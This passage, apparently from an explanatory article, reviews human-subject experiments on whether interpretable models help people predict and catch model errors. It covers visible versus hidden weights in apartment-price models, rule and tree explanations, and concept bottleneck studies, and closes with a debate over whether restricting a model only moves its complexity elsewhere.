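| Model shown | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between own estimate and model's prediction | Error of own estimate | Own estimate for the invented apartment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, weights visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 | $1.48 million |
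| Eight inputs, weights visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 | $1.38 million |
| Two inputs, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 | $1.36 million |
| Eight inputs, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 | $1.25 million |

People who saw the two weights guessed the model's predictions best, with an error 36 per cent lower than that of people who had the same model with its weights hidden. This supports the interpretability hypothesis, if interpretability means simulatability. But people who saw eight weights guessed worse than those who saw none, as Lipton's point about size suggests. Even with two weights, most people probably estimated instead of doing the sum. An exact calculation would have been wrong by at most $50,000, because the researchers rounded the predictions to the nearest $100,000.

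Being able to guess the model's predictions did not lead people to follow them more closely. The researchers had expected people who could see the workings of a two-input model to follow it more closely than people given an eight-input model with hidden workings, but they found no significant difference. Following the model more closely would have improved participants' estimates for ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate than they were. All four groups given a model still did much better than people without one, whose average error was $331,000.

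Surprisingly, people who could see the model's weights stayed closer to its inflated prediction for the invented apartment than people who could not, by about $120,000 with two inputs and $130,000 with eight. For another overpriced apartment, with two bathrooms and one bedroom, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's prediction, but people who saw the weights made less accurate estimates.

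### Why visible weights made mistakes harder to catch

A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave similar results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw any model. Seeing the model's weights then no longer made people worse at correcting its mistakes.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. One is information overload, since a display full of weights may distract people from an apartment's odd features. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one already has in mind. In the first two experiments, participants could see their guess of the model's prediction while making their own estimate, so those who understood the model best were looking at an inflated price. In the third experiment, participants saw their own earlier estimate instead.

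The fourth experiment, with 800 people, left out the guessing step and used only the two-input model. Half the participants saw a warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again corrected the model's mistakes less, but only when there was no warning. Since nobody had made a guess to anchor on, overload alone may be enough to cause the problem. The warning also told people to take the unusual layout into account, so those who saw it had less to notice on their own.

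These experiments are strong evidence that showing people how a model works doesn't always help them oversee it. They are weaker evidence about restrictions, because the hidden and visible models were equally simple weighted sums, and no experiment compared a restricted network with an unrestricted one.

### How the length and form of rules affect readers

Other experiments varied the explanation. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) gave people sets of if-then rules of differing complexity. Almost every kind of added complexity slowed people down, but extra lines and newly defined concepts slowed them much more than repeated variables did.

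A designer can shorten a set of rules by naming a condition that recurs in them. For example, if several medical rules mention "a temperature above 38 degrees and a cough", the designer could define this once as "feverish cold" and use the name afterwards. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) started from the hypothesis that shortening rules this way would save time. The 2018 result gives a reason to doubt this, because readers must learn each new name before they can use it.

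How accurately people predict a network's answers can depend more on the form of an explanation than on its length. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) trained small neural networks to classify wines and mushrooms from six measurements, then approximated each network with a decision tree and with a weighted sum. In the main study, 340 people saw the tree, the weights or a mixture of the two, and predicted the network's answers. They did half of the trials from memory.

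People who could see the tree correctly predicted 78.7 per cent of the answers about mushrooms, compared with 65.6 per cent for people who could see the weights. Guessing would give 50 per cent. On wine, people working from memory did better with the weights (72.3 per cent) than with the tree (63.9 per cent). The researchers suggest that the tree suited the mushroom data because its relationships were less linear. The same restriction, such as allowing only weighted sums, may therefore make one problem easier to follow and another harder.

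People found it much harder to change the network's answer than to predict it. When asked to alter one measurement of a wine so that the network would classify it differently, they succeeded 43.6 per cent of the time with weights and 26.8 per cent with a tree. A rejected loan applicant who wants to know what would get the loan approved faces the same kind of task.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues also compared trees two and three levels deep, and sums with three and six weights. These differences in size had no significant effect on accuracy, but the range was narrow. The explanations also only approximated the network, agreeing with it on 90 per cent of the examples. A person who followed one perfectly would still have been wrong a tenth of the time, which would not happen if the tree or the sum were the model itself.

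### Whether concepts and prototypes help people spot wrong predictions

Concept bottlenecks allow a more direct test, because people see part of the model's calculation. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole et al., 2026) tested them on 705 people in two studies. In one, participants had to identify fraudulent emails, using concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, they had to tell apart two species of sparrow, using concepts such as "striped chest". Each model had six concepts. The researchers trained its predictor separately from its encoder, which left little room for leakage.

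Each participant judged ten items, of which the model got eight right and two wrong. Some people had no help, some saw only the model's answer, some also saw the concepts, and some could change the concepts and watch the answer update. The table shows the percentage of items that people classified correctly:

| Help given | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer only | 81% | 79% |
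| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and adjustable concepts | 83% | 83% |

The small differences between the three kinds of help were not statistically significant. But when the model was wrong about an email, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for people who saw only the model's answer. That difference was only just significant, and the sparrow study found no significant gain of this kind.

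About a third of the people who could adjust the concepts never did so. Those who did mostly used the feature sensibly. In the sparrow study, they changed 33 per cent of the concepts the model had got wrong and only 5 per cent of those it had got right. Excluding the people who never adjusted anything, accuracy in this group was 86 per cent, significantly higher than with the answer alone. This may be because more attentive people were more likely to try the feature, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because excluding the same kind of participant made no difference in the email study.

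*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 104 lay people played blackjack with advice from a model. Seeing the model's concepts improved their choice of moves. Adjusting the concepts made them agree with the model more often but did not significantly improve their play, so some of the added trust was misplaced. Bogani and colleagues criticise the study for having only 13 people in each group and for using sliders to adjust concepts that are either true or false.

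Furby and colleagues also tested 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology, who each diagnosed skin conditions from ten photographs. The clinicians' adjustments generally left the concepts at least as accurate as before, but the model's diagnoses did not improve overall. This fits Verghese and colleagues' finding that an accurate correction can make a prediction worse. The clinicians' own diagnoses were about equally accurate whether or not they made adjustments (78.6 and 78.0 per cent), but the study was too small to detect a modest benefit.

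There is less evidence about prototype networks, which classify an image by comparing parts of it with stored parts of training images. For example, a network might identify a bird's species because its head resembles a stored picture of that species' head. *HIVE* (2021) tested two of these networks and two other methods, with 50 people in each study. Participants tended to believe a prediction was correct once they had seen an explanation for it, which makes errors hard to spot. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the test sorted the prototypes by class and hid how strongly each one matched the image. Participants therefore did not see the comparison that the network makes.

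### What short tests with small models leave open

Apart from the 12 clinicians, the participants in the studies of apartments, emails, sparrows, wine and blackjack were mostly lay people. They may not resemble an engineer looking for a fault or a regulator examining a lender's model. Even among lay people, the results cover only those who followed the instructions. Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded 300 people, almost as many as they kept, for failing a test of whether they understood the explanations.

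The tasks were also brief. The wine and mushroom study took an average of 51 minutes, and participants in the email and sparrow studies never learned whether their answers were right. They had little chance to learn over time when to distrust the model. The apartment experiments also don't show whether people who rejected a bad prediction understood what caused it, because the researchers recorded only their estimates.

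Most of these studies also used models with few inputs or concepts. The apartment, wine and mushroom models had at most eight inputs, and the email and sparrow models had six concepts, although the clinicians' model had 22. None of the experiments tested whether people could follow a weight-sparse transformer or a Kolmogorov–Arnold network. The results therefore can't show whether specialists with weeks to study such a network would understand it better than an ordinary one of similar accuracy.

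### Whether restriction only moves the complexity

*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that large networks are hard to understand mainly because of what they have learned, so no restriction could make a very capable model easy to read. People write about a vast range of real and imaginary things, and a model that predicts all this text well has to represent a great deal about the world, whatever its design. The essay therefore predicts that any system able to match a transformer at this task would also be very hard to interpret at first.

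It adds that every known route to general intelligence, including the brain, uses huge numbers of simple connected units. Of these, networks made of matrices may be the easiest to study, because anyone with the file can read every weight and the calculations run in a fixed order. In a brain, just measuring the connection strengths would be a huge task, and the neurons fire at different times.

If this is right, restricting one part of a model on a hard task moves the complexity to another part, such as the encoder in a concept bottleneck model. A weighted sum of engineered inputs can approach a deep network's accuracy, but the inputs then become the hard part to understand. An additive model leaves out interactions instead of moving the complexity elsewhere, so it loses accuracy when interactions matter.

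But the argument establishes only a minimum level of complexity. A complicated function can't have a short exact description, yet a network may be far more complicated than its function requires. For example, the network that computed x₁ used six connections when one would do. Gao and colleagues' sparse models had much smaller circuits than equally accurate dense models, so some of the dense models' complexity was probably unnecessary for those tasks. The essay does not measure how close current networks are to the minimum.

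Two equally complex objects can also differ in how easy they are to use. A telephone directory with a million names has the same entries in alphabetical or random order. A reader can find any name in about 20 steps in the alphabetical directory by repeatedly halving the range, but could need a million steps in the random one. Alphabetical order doesn't help someone who has a number and wants the name, just as a monotonicity constraint answers few questions beyond those about the direction of an effect. The essay accepts part of this point, since it ranks some designs as easier to inspect than others and acknowledges that people may improve on current ones.

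In the apartment experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see from the model's weights that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, so they designed an apartment that would reveal the error. Showing participants the same weights made them less likely to notice the mistake. Seeing a model's workings may therefore be more useful to someone checking it for faults before it goes into use than to someone using it to make a quick decision. For people making quick decisions, the researchers suggest hiding the weights until a user asks for them and training another model to flag unusual cases.

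Software can also describe single weights, and it succeeded much more often in a sparse model than in a comparable dense one. Sparsity therefore seems to make a network easier for software to describe, even when the network is too large for a person to follow. A person who relies on these descriptions doesn't need to simulate the network, but does need a reliable way to test whether they are true.
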